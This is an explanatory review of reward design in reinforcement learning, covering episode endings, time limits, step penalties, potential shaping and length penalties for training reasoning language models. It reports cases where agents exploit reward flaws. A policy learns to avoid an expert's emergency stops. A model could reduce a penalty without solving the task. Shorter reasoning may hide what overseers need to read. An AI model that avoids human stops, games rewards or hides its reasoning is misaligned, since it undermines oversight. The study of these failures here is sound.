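Assigning the same value to every ending fails when only some endings are successes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested imitation algorithms in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In a third, touching lava ends the episode. The paper's "neutral" reward, log(D) − log(1−D), can be positive or negative.

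| Reward | Only the goal ends the episode | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never positive | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned value for the ended state | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | **0.97** | **0.91** | **0.97** |

The method of Kostrikov and colleagues had a low success rate with four doors, which Jena and colleagues attribute to the method learning a single value for all endings. Because the expert's episodes also end, that value can be high, and the agent can receive it even when it ends the episode through the wrong door.

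The evidence for neutral rewards is weaker than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from three training runs, and Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the competing method. Their proof that a neutral reward prevents both looping and early quitting assumes a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same kind of reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert. They found that agents then learn to end episodes early.

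Recent work on generative models also has to set rewards and penalties for how an episode ends. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model that draws an image, inspects it and revises it until the model declares the image done. In the main version, stopping on a wrong image brings a penalty of 0.5 and stopping on a correct one earns nothing extra, so stopping breaks even only if the model is certain. Adding a bonus for stopping on correct images and a penalty for editing them lowered the break-even confidence to 50%. With these changes, 112 of the model's 116 failures came from stopping on a wrong image, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. The comparison used one training run for each version.

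*ESPO* (2026) stops a language model's attempts during training when they are going badly. The model gets no reward before the stop and a fixed penalty for failure at the stop. *ESPO* uses this instead of a per-step penalty that depends on the model's state, because the model could learn to reduce such a penalty without solving the problem.

### Time limits

Running out of time also ends an episode, and the penalty for it should depend on why the limit exists. If the shop closes at six, a late parcel is a failed delivery. But if the designer stops the run after 15 steps just to start a new one, the delivery hasn't failed, and the robot would have arrived eventually.

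Suppose the courier has a minimum-time reward of −1 per step, and training stops every trip after 15 steps. The uneven route is equally likely to take 2 or 20 steps, so its true average return is −11, worse than the steady route's −10. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending with no further reward to come, it records the long trip as −15 instead of −20. The uneven route then averages −8.5 and wrongly appears better than the steady one. The same error favours any route whose slow trips are cut off.

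*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a remedy for each kind of limit. If the limit only cuts training short, the algorithm should add its estimate of the future reward from the last state, which is called *bootstrapping*. For the courier at step 15, that estimate is −5, which restores the correct total of −20. If the limit is part of the task, the value after it is zero, apart from any penalty for failure, and the agent needs to observe the time remaining.

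They show why with a two-state game. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every step until time runs out. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this policy, and in any game longer than one step its best choice is never to jump.

In another of their tasks, a car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but has a 10% risk of collision. The agent that observed the time remaining learned to vary its risk-taking with the time left and the distance to the exit, while agents that didn't observe the time settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

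Whether to give an agent a clock or bootstrap at the time limit can depend on the task, even for the same simulated robot. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a limit of 300 steps and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance by falling. This is sensible if the task really ends after 300 steps, but useless if the robot has to keep going. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

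Cut-offs also occur when a person stops the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes a policy while an expert can press an emergency stop. The researchers attached no penalty to stops, but when the algorithm treated each one as a real ending, the agent learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode removed the rewards the agent could have collected later, and that loss acted as a large penalty. The researchers instead record a stop as a cut-off, so the value of the next state still counts.

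## Choosing a formulation the agent can learn from

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but differ enormously in how long an agent needs to find it. The agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn the way there, and until then it can learn only from the rewards it receives along the way.

### Why a step penalty helps an agent explore

*Q-learning*, one of the simplest learning algorithms, keeps a table with one number for every action in every state. This number, the *Q-value*, estimates the return from taking the action and then behaving as well as possible. When nothing depends on chance, the algorithm can update the table after each step with

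new Q-value = reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the table usually starts at zero.

Suppose the courier has to cross ten rooms in a row to deliver its parcel. The first room has one door, which leads to the second. Every other room has two identical doors, one leading onward and the other to a chute back to the first room.

If the only reward is a bonus at the goal, every step before the first delivery has a reward of 0 and leads to a state whose Q-values are all 0. The table therefore doesn't change and the robot chooses doors at random until it makes its first delivery, which takes 1,534 steps on average. Each additional room roughly doubles this number, and with 20 rooms it is over 1.5 million.

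Now suppose each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. When the robot first enters the second room, both doors have a Q-value of 0. If it takes the chute, that door's value drops to −2, which is −1 for the step and −1 for the step out of the first room. The other door still has a value of 0, so the robot takes it on the next visit. Even if the robot picks the chute every time two doors tie, it makes its first delivery after 83 steps.

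Researchers had concluded that the number of steps needed to learn a task from scratch often grows exponentially with the task's size. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change to the rewards or the starting values removes this problem. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), describing this result in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, write that Q-learning with a step penalty first reaches the goal within a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This bound applies to deterministic tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

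*Exploration with and without a Map* adds that no algorithm that starts without knowing where its actions lead can achieve a bound of lower order that holds for all tasks. Remembering a map can still help a great deal in some tasks. In one task with 101 states, plain Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974.

The penalty works because it makes every true value negative, so a starting value of zero is optimistic and an untried action looks better than it is. A designer who prefers a goal bonus can get the same effect by starting the table with high values. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) analyses both remedies. By the identity for certain durations, an agent with a discounted bonus of 1 and a table that starts at 1/γ takes the same actions as one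 with a discounted penalty of 1 per step and a table that starts at 0, if both break ties the same way.

Starting values are harder to control in a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others, but a step penalty still seems to help. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, trained a network on Mountain Car with an extra-deep valley. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the car learned faster if the researchers returned it to the start at random, because this cut short long excursions in the wrong direction. With −1 per step, resets made little difference, since finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty. In the ordinary valley, the car found the goal reliably, and resets didn't help with either reward.

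In another of their tasks, a grid with a windy cliff edge, changing γ did not speed up learning but changed the best route. A lower γ favoured a longer path away from the edge, whereas it makes the stairs more attractive for the courier. The effects differ because a fall from the cliff carries a large immediate penalty and the courier's fall carries none.

### A robot arm trained with three rewards

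A step penalty makes the agent explore faster than a goal bonus does, but it isn't necessarily the fastest reward to learn from. A designer can also reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Vasan and colleagues compared three reward designs on their simulated two-joint arm, using an easy version of the task and a hard one with a smaller target.

| Design | Reward per step | End of episode |
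|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each design, using the same algorithm and settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, followed by the contact reward. Minimum-time agents learned most slowly, and their progress varied more from run to run. But when all the final policies were tested on 500 episodes each, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside it longer.

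When scored on the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as the policies trained on that reward in the easy task, and better in the hard one. On the hard task, then, agents trained on the guiding reward had not found the best policy for it. So a difference between maximizing the guiding reward and finishing quickly can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison changes more than the reward. Only the minimum-time design requires the arm to stop at the target, and the other agents had trouble stopping there. All the agents also trained with γ = 0.99, so the minimum-time agents learned from a discounted penalty, although the task as specified has no discount.

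Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images, with five runs on each. They report that learning took two to three hours, but their figures for each robot are 1.1 to 1.25 hours of experience for three of them and 4.4 hours for the fourth, excluding resets and battery charging. On the two robot arms where they compared rewards, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward.

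Whether a robot learned at all depended on how often it reached the goal by chance before training. Vasan and colleagues counted these chance successes over 20,000 steps of random movement and considered an average of 10 enough. The algorithm learns from batches of 256 steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a success. The test takes at most about half an hour on a real robot, so a designer can run it before committing to a step penalty.

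If the count is too low, the designer can change the time limit. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the goal but also more time to stay stuck somewhere useless. One robot arm had about 13 chance successes with limits of 3 or 6 seconds and fewer than 8 with a limit of 30 seconds.

A later experiment supports the finding about slow learning but not the one about better final policies. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent turns a crystal in an X-ray instrument until it reaches a target orientation. With −1 per step and 100 at the goal, the agent learned more slowly than with a reward for each useful turn, but it performed equally well by the end of training. The reward for useful turns shrank as the step number increased, so both versions favoured speed, which may be why they led to equal final performance.

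### Rewards along the way

Intermediate rewards can greatly speed up learning when the agent can collect each one only once. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained a Pac-Man agent with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 episodes, it won 0.6% of games. When they added a reward of 1 for each food pellet, it won 78%. When they also added a reward of 1 for each step it survived, it won only 2.5%, because it dodged the ghost instead of eating.

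Even one-time rewards can affect the agent's route. Zhai and colleagues prove that when several paths lead to the goal, rewarding subgoals can make a successful path much quicker to find, but the agent may not find the shortest one.

The size of these rewards matters too. Sowerby and colleagues used linear programming to search for rewards that lead to a chosen policy and are easy to learn from. They looked for a large *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In a corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the gap was 0.0024 for a goal bonus of 1 and 0.0485 for a penalty of 1 per step, and the agent learned faster with the penalty.

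The gap is probably not the cause for this pair, though. The second gap is 20 times the first, and 20 is 1/(1−γ), the factor by which the two rewards differ in the identity. A goal bonus of 20 would produce the same gap as the penalty, but an agent whose table starts at zero would still act at random until it first received the bonus.

The gap is more useful for comparing guiding rewards. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the corridor. With a reward of −0.7 at every subgoal and −1 elsewhere, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals, but it learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. Their best design gave every state its own reward, but another design that also did this had a gap near zero and performed much worse.

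Their method needs a detailed model of the task, which the designer rarely has. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that needs only a rough ranking of states into tiers. The penalty for one step in a tier must be larger than the total discounted penalty for staying forever in the next tier up. At γ = 0.95, the rewards could be 0 at the goal and −0.1, −2.1 and −42.1 in successively worse tiers.

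The paper proves that the agent's policy is *Pareto-optimal* if the states are divided into a goal, obstacles and everything else, and the episode ends at the goal or an obstacle. This means that if another policy is more likely to have reached the goal by some point in time, or less likely to have hit an obstacle, it must do worse on one of these measures at some point. The guarantee is weak, since for the courier it rules out only the exit if a breakdown and the exit both count as obstacles, and the designer must still choose among the three routes.

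Agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a step penalty, both with Q-learning and with neural networks in three small visual mazes. More tiers usually helped, but in one maze, using more than five slowed learning. This was probably because the researchers scaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which left the better tiers almost indistinguishable.

### Speeding up learning without changing the best policy

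Potential shaping, used earlier to turn a goal bonus into a step penalty, is the safe way to add guiding rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that it preserves the best policy, and that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to unless the designer knows more about the task.

The proof is simplest without discounting. If the agent passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃, the added rewards are

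(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. With discounting, the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps add up to γ^N × Φ_N − Φ₀. The starting potential Φ₀ is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best.

In the building with ten rooms, the designer could set the potential to minus the number of steps left to the goal, so that it rises from −10 in the first room to 0 at the goal. With the penalty of 1 per step, a step forward then gives a total reward of 0, while the chute from the seventh room gives −7. A robot that picks the chute at every tie makes its first delivery after 64 steps, instead of 83 without shaping. By then it has learned the best route, while the robot without shaping still underestimates the distance and will try some chutes again.

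The potential of the last state does not cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this.

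The same calculation shows why a constant added to every step can change the best policy. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, adding c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential −c/(1−γ). If the final state keeps this potential, the added total is

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

which depends on the length T of the episode, so the constant can lead to early quitting or to greater risks. At γ = 0.99, a courier with a goal bonus of 1 takes the steady route. If the designer adds −0.1 per step just to encourage exploration, the steady route is worth −0.05 and the shortcut 0.48, so the courier takes the stairs.

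Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it can slow learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves exactly like an agent without shaping that has each state's potential added to its initial Q-values. A badly chosen potential is therefore equivalent to bad initial Q-values.

*Tiered Reward* ran into this problem when it used its tiers as potentials on top of a step penalty. In a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than with the penalty alone, because the potentials can add more reward than the penalty takes away. For example, at γ = 0.95, moving from a state with a potential of −42.1 to another in the same tier adds −0.95 × 42.1 + 42.1, or about 2.1, while the penalty is only 1. Actions the agent has already tried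 then look better than untried ones, so it keeps repeating them. Very high starting values largely fixed the problem.

Even with an ideal potential, an agent needs suitable initial Q-values to learn quickly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* used the true value of each state as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, while those that started at or very near zero learned quickly.

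For neural networks, where starting values are hard to set, the paper suggests adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This doesn't change the best policy. However, with a step penalty of 1, γ = 0.99 and starting values of zero, the recommended constant adds 100 to the reward for ending the episode, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. Early in training, the agent may therefore head for the first ending it finds.

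## Rewarding language models for shorter reasoning

When developers train a language model on problems with known answers, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Each token is a step, the text so far is the state, and a special token ends the episode. Unlike the courier in the building with ten rooms, the model can usually solve some of the problems before this training begins, so it has successes to learn from at the start.

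Like the maze robot, the model has no incentive to finish quickly, although a longer answer takes longer to arrive and uses more computing time and memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that a company that wants to offer reasoning to billions of users has to use fewer tokens.

Much of the length of a model's reasoning seems unnecessary. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the shortest correct answer a model had found so far to each training problem. After about 55 rounds of training, these shortest answers averaged around 1,000 tokens, while the model's typical answer was still about 6,300. Some of the shortest answers were probably lucky guesses, so the model's reasoning can't be shortened by as much as the gap suggests.

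Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. To calculate each answer's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A length penalty therefore affects training only through comparisons within a group, which causes several of its failures.

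### The main reward designs

Let n be the number of reasoning tokens in an answer. A correct answer gets a reward of γ^n with discounting, or 1 − cn with a linear length penalty on correct answers, where c is the penalty per token. A wrong answer gets 0 in both cases.

Other designs judge length against the rest of the group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe the version that the Kimi team published in 2025 for its model Kimi k1.5. Each answer gets a length score of

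x = 0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

so the shortest answer in the group scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer earns 1 + βx, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer earns βx if x is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose by being long but can't gain by being short. If β is below 2, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

A simpler approach is to set a token budget. ThinkPrune cuts every answer off at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward of 0 to any answer the model hasn't finished by then. L1 writes a target length b into the prompt and subtracts α|b − n| from the reward, where n is the answer's length in tokens, so an answer that is too short is penalized as well as one that is too long.

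Here is what each design gives four answers to one question.

| Reward | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 1,200 tokens | Correct, 2,400 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, γ = 0.9995 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Linear penalty on correct answers, c = 0.0005 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Relative to the group, β = 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cut-off at 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
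| Target of 1,000 tokens, α = 0.0005 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

Other designs penalise individual reasoning steps instead of the whole answer, so they need a measure of what each step contributes.

### Discounting in practice

The theory in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* puts accuracy first and length second when γ is close enough to 1. To test it, the researchers used the reward

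γ^n × correctness + format reward

where the format reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

They discount only the correctness reward. Discounting the format reward too would bring back the incentive to fail quickly, because a wrong answer in the right format would earn more if it were shorter. They also count only the tokens inside the reasoning tags. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

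Discounting can also make training collapse. If the model changes too fast, it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To slow the change, the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by how far the two models' token probabilities differ. A fixed reference would permanently limit how far the model could move, so they replace it at regular intervals with a copy of the current model. This lets the model change a lot over training, but only gradually. They tuned the penalty's strength and the replacement interval on undiscounted training, then kept the same values for the discounted runs.

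The researchers looked for the lowest γ that preserved training accuracy. They used a bisection search, moving γ closer to 1 if accuracy dropped and further from 1 if it held, in progressively smaller steps. A discounted model writes less, so it trains on less text per problem. Where this mattered, they adjusted the number of answers per question so that the models with and without discounting trained on similar amounts of text.

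The experiments compared discounted and undiscounted training on four models. Some of the results follow, including those on tests from two American school competitions, AMC and AIME.

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
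| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses got 13% to 43% shorter on every test, and accuracy mostly held steady. The large accuracy gains on AMC 2023 deserve some caution because the test has only 40 questions, so ten points is four questions. Both models became slightly less accurate on the OLYMPIAD problems.

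The researchers tried several discount factors (γ) and reported, for each model and dataset, the one that gave the shortest responses while matching undiscounted accuracy in training. This is a sensible way to choose γ, and the accuracy figures in the table come from separate test questions, but a typical γ might not do as well. In a further experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses and could reduce accuracy. The models' responses were also fairly short before this training. Models built for long reasoning often write ten times as much, and the same γ would have a far larger effect at that length.

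### When a long correct answer ranks below a wrong one

If only correct answers are penalized, by c per token, a correct answer longer than 1/c tokens ranks below a wrong one, which can't happen with discounting. If the designer also penalizes wrong answers per token, a correct answer ranks below any wrong answer that is more than 1/c tokens shorter.

This line is easy to cross by accident because answers to different problems vary so much in length. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) started from a small reasoning model that wrote an average of 1,683 tokens per GSM8K problem and 12,158 per AIME 2025 problem. With c = 0.0001, a correct answer earns less than zero if it is longer than 10,000 tokens. A correct answer of average length then earns 0.83 on GSM8K but −0.22 on AIME, where the model would do better to just write down a wrong number. To keep correct answers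 above zero up to the 16,384 tokens allowed in the paper's tests, c has to be below 0.000061, but then cutting 1,000 tokens from a GSM8K answer adds only 0.06 to the reward.

Comparing answers within a group makes this problem worse. Suppose the model gives four answers to a hard question. Three are wrong and earn 0, and one is correct but takes 2,400 tokens. With c = 0.0005, the correct answer earns −0.20 and the group's mean is −0.05. The correct answer therefore has a negative advantage and the wrong ones have a positive advantage, so training pushes the model away from the only correct answer it found.

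Discounting doesn't do this, but it can still discourage correct answers. In the first table, the correct 2,400-token answer has a discounted reward of 0.30, which is below the group's mean of 0.42. Training therefore discourages that answer, though less than it discourages the wrong one.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, found a second way for wrong answers to gain. They gave 0 to an ordinary wrong answer and −1 to any answer that ran past the maximum length, which about a tenth of their model's answers did by repeating themselves. If six answers in a group of eight run over and the other two are wrong, the mean reward is −0.75, so the two wrong answers get positive advantages. They fix this by adjusting the advantages after calculating them, so that a wrong answer's advantage can't be above zero and a correct answer's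 can't be below the smallest positive value in the group.

Another remedy is a penalty that grows more slowly. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, does not penalize a successful attempt for its first N tokens. A success with a longer length of n tokens earns a reward of 1 − α ln(n/N). Beyond N, doubling the length subtracts the same amount whether the attempt had 5,000 tokens or 50,000. With α = 0.2, each doubling subtracts 0.14, and a success would have to be 148N tokens long to score as low as a failure.

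### Too much pressure on easy questions

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why linear penalties fail. First, when a group contains wrong answers with no length reward, the mean no longer reflects how long a correct answer has to be. Second, a fixed c is too harsh for hard problems, where the model needs the tokens, and too lenient for easy ones. Their method compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another and multiplies the length term by the share of the group that is correct, so length has almost no effect on the reward for questions the model rarely solves.

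| Training of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness reward only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The method does better than the linear penalty on both tests, but the figures don't fit the second half of the explanation. The linear penalty lowered accuracy most on the easy problems, where it removed three quarters of the tokens and left accuracy 9 points lower than training on correctness alone did. On AIME the loss was under 2 points. A second model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% with answers of only 224 tokens.

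Division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. With c = 0.0001, correct answers of 400 and 500 tokens earn 0.96 and 0.95, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. A pair with one right and one wrong answer would get the same advantages. When the model solves a question every time, the rewards differ only because of length, and the algorithm favors shorter answers equally strongly however small c is. Peng and colleagues' own method doesn't divide the correctness reward in this way, so their comparison changes more than the penalty.

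*FrogNano* avoids the problem by discarding every question on which all attempts succeed or all fail, a check it makes before applying the length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) instead shortens answers only on problems the model has already mastered. Both rules protect hard questions, but the second needs a gentle penalty because it applies the penalty where the division makes it strongest.

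### Brief and mostly wrong

The clearest collapse occurred in an experiment where long correct answers earned nothing. Bian and colleagues' method records the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length earns 1, a longer correct answer earns a reduced reward r, and a wrong answer earns 0. They trained the same small model with four values of r.

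| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

The indifference point explains the pattern. If careful reasoning succeeds with probability q and a quick answer with probability p, the quick answer has the higher average reward when p is greater than r × q. At r = 0.5, the model gains by answering quickly as long as it loses less than half its accuracy. At r = 0, a quick answer with any chance of being correct has a higher average reward than a slow answer that is certain to be correct. The record also never goes back up, so one lucky guess can set a target that careful reasoning can't meet.

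Bian and colleagues chose r = 0.5 and describe their method as improving accuracy while shortening answers. That is true relative to the model before training, but the model trained with r = 0.5 scored 7 points lower on AIME 2024 than the one trained with r = 0.7, while using 29% fewer tokens.

Training on correctness usually raises accuracy even without a length penalty, so in most of this work it matters whether a model trained for shorter reasoning is compared with the original model or with one trained only on correctness. Tan and colleagues report both comparisons for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method cut the average answer from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens and raised accuracy over four tests from 69.3% to 71.1%. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens. On the two AIME tests, their model scored 2 to 3 points lower than plain GRPO, which they attribute to the loss of reasoning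 steps that hard problems need.

*HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty leads to short wrong answers. To put correctness first, it multiplies an accuracy term by a length term, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. But a correct answer that exceeds the length budget also earns 0, which is the rule that failed badly in Bian and colleagues' experiment. Multiplying the terms is therefore not enough by itself, and the budget, which adapts during training, must also leave enough room for correct answers.

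### Budgets instead of prices

Like a deadline, a token budget gives a model no incentive to shorten answers that are already short. Peng and colleagues found that ThinkPrune with a 4,000-token limit averaged 4,590 tokens per answer over the four tests, close to the linear penalty's 4,747. Its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 64.6% for the linear penalty. On GSM8K, ThinkPrune left answers at 1,138 tokens, while the linear penalty cut them to 421.

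*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) has the model solve several problems within one shared token budget and rewards it only for correct answers. If four problems share 4,000 tokens, the model can finish all four at 1,000 tokens each, but only three at 1,300 each. The extra tokens therefore have an opportunity cost. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) formalizes this argument and contrasts it with a fixed penalty per token, which applies whether or not the token takes room from another problem.

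In the first paper's experiments, training with explicit length penalties collapsed, while training with the shared budget stayed stable. This suggests that a per-token penalty needs a careful choice of c, and that a budget needs less careful tuning. The researchers' conclusion that constraints are generally better than penalties is too broad, because several of the penalties described above, including the discounted reward, were used in training without a collapse.

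*LACONIC* (2026) combines the two. The designer picks a token budget for the average answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of the length penalty during training to meet it. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and all other settings unchanged, average length quickly fell below the budget and stayed near it. The designer no longer has to search for c, but still has to choose a suitable budget for the problems.

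### Which steps to shorten

A penalty on the whole answer applies equally to a key deduction and a third recheck. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, they calculate how likely the model would be to write the correct answer if it stopped reasoning there. The step's gain, g, is the increase in the logarithm of this probability.

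A correct answer has a total penalty only if it is longer than the median correct answer in its group:

P = λ × (n − median)/median

Each step's share of the penalty P is proportional to e^(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain and τ controls how strongly usefulness counts. For example, if λ = 1, the median length is 1,000 tokens and a four-step answer has 1,500 tokens, then P is 0.5. If the first three steps gain nothing and the fourth gains 2τ, the first three lose 0.16 each and the fourth loses 0.02. Each step also earns a reward for raising the probability of the correct answer above its previous high.

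To test the measure, Li and colleagues deleted single steps from correct solutions and let the model continue without them. Removing a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random one by 5.5 and a low-scoring one by 1.3. They then compared several penalties on a small model using six tests in mathematics, science and coding.

| Reward and penalty | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
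|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and step gains, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| The same, excess length spread evenly | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, excess length spread by usefulness | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty per step gave the shortest answers but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Spreading the penalty according to usefulness did best overall, but its advantage over an even spread was almost entirely that it used 21% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, the even spread was more accurate, at 25.4% against 23.3%. Rewarding useful steps, without any penalty, produced most of the improvement in accuracy.

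Tan and colleagues take a simpler view of which steps are redundant. They find the first sentence that reaches the correct answer and reduce the training weight of the reasoning after it, according to how often the model rechecks or starts again. With their settings, four rechecks or restarts reduce the weight to 0.57. The drawback is that a check that looks redundant in training could catch a mistake on a new problem, where the model isn't given the correct answer. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the penalty by the role of each chunk of reasoning, which at least makes it possible to treat checking differently from repetition.

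### What developers report

Companies confirm that they use length penalties, but they rarely publish enough detail to compare them with the research above, though the Kimi k1.5 formula is an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). Users choose how much reasoning a question gets, so developers don't have to find a single penalty that suits every question.

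Meta trained Muse Spark to maximise correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. Then the penalty led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its performance rose further. If this pattern is common, a researcher who stops training when solutions are shortest will underestimate how long and how accurate the final model's solutions would be.

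### Whether shorter reasoning still explains the answer

People who supervise language models read the written reasoning to see how a model reached its answer and whether anything improper influenced it. Rewarding shorter reasoning could make this harder if the model leaves out parts that a reader needs but that don't affect the checker's result.

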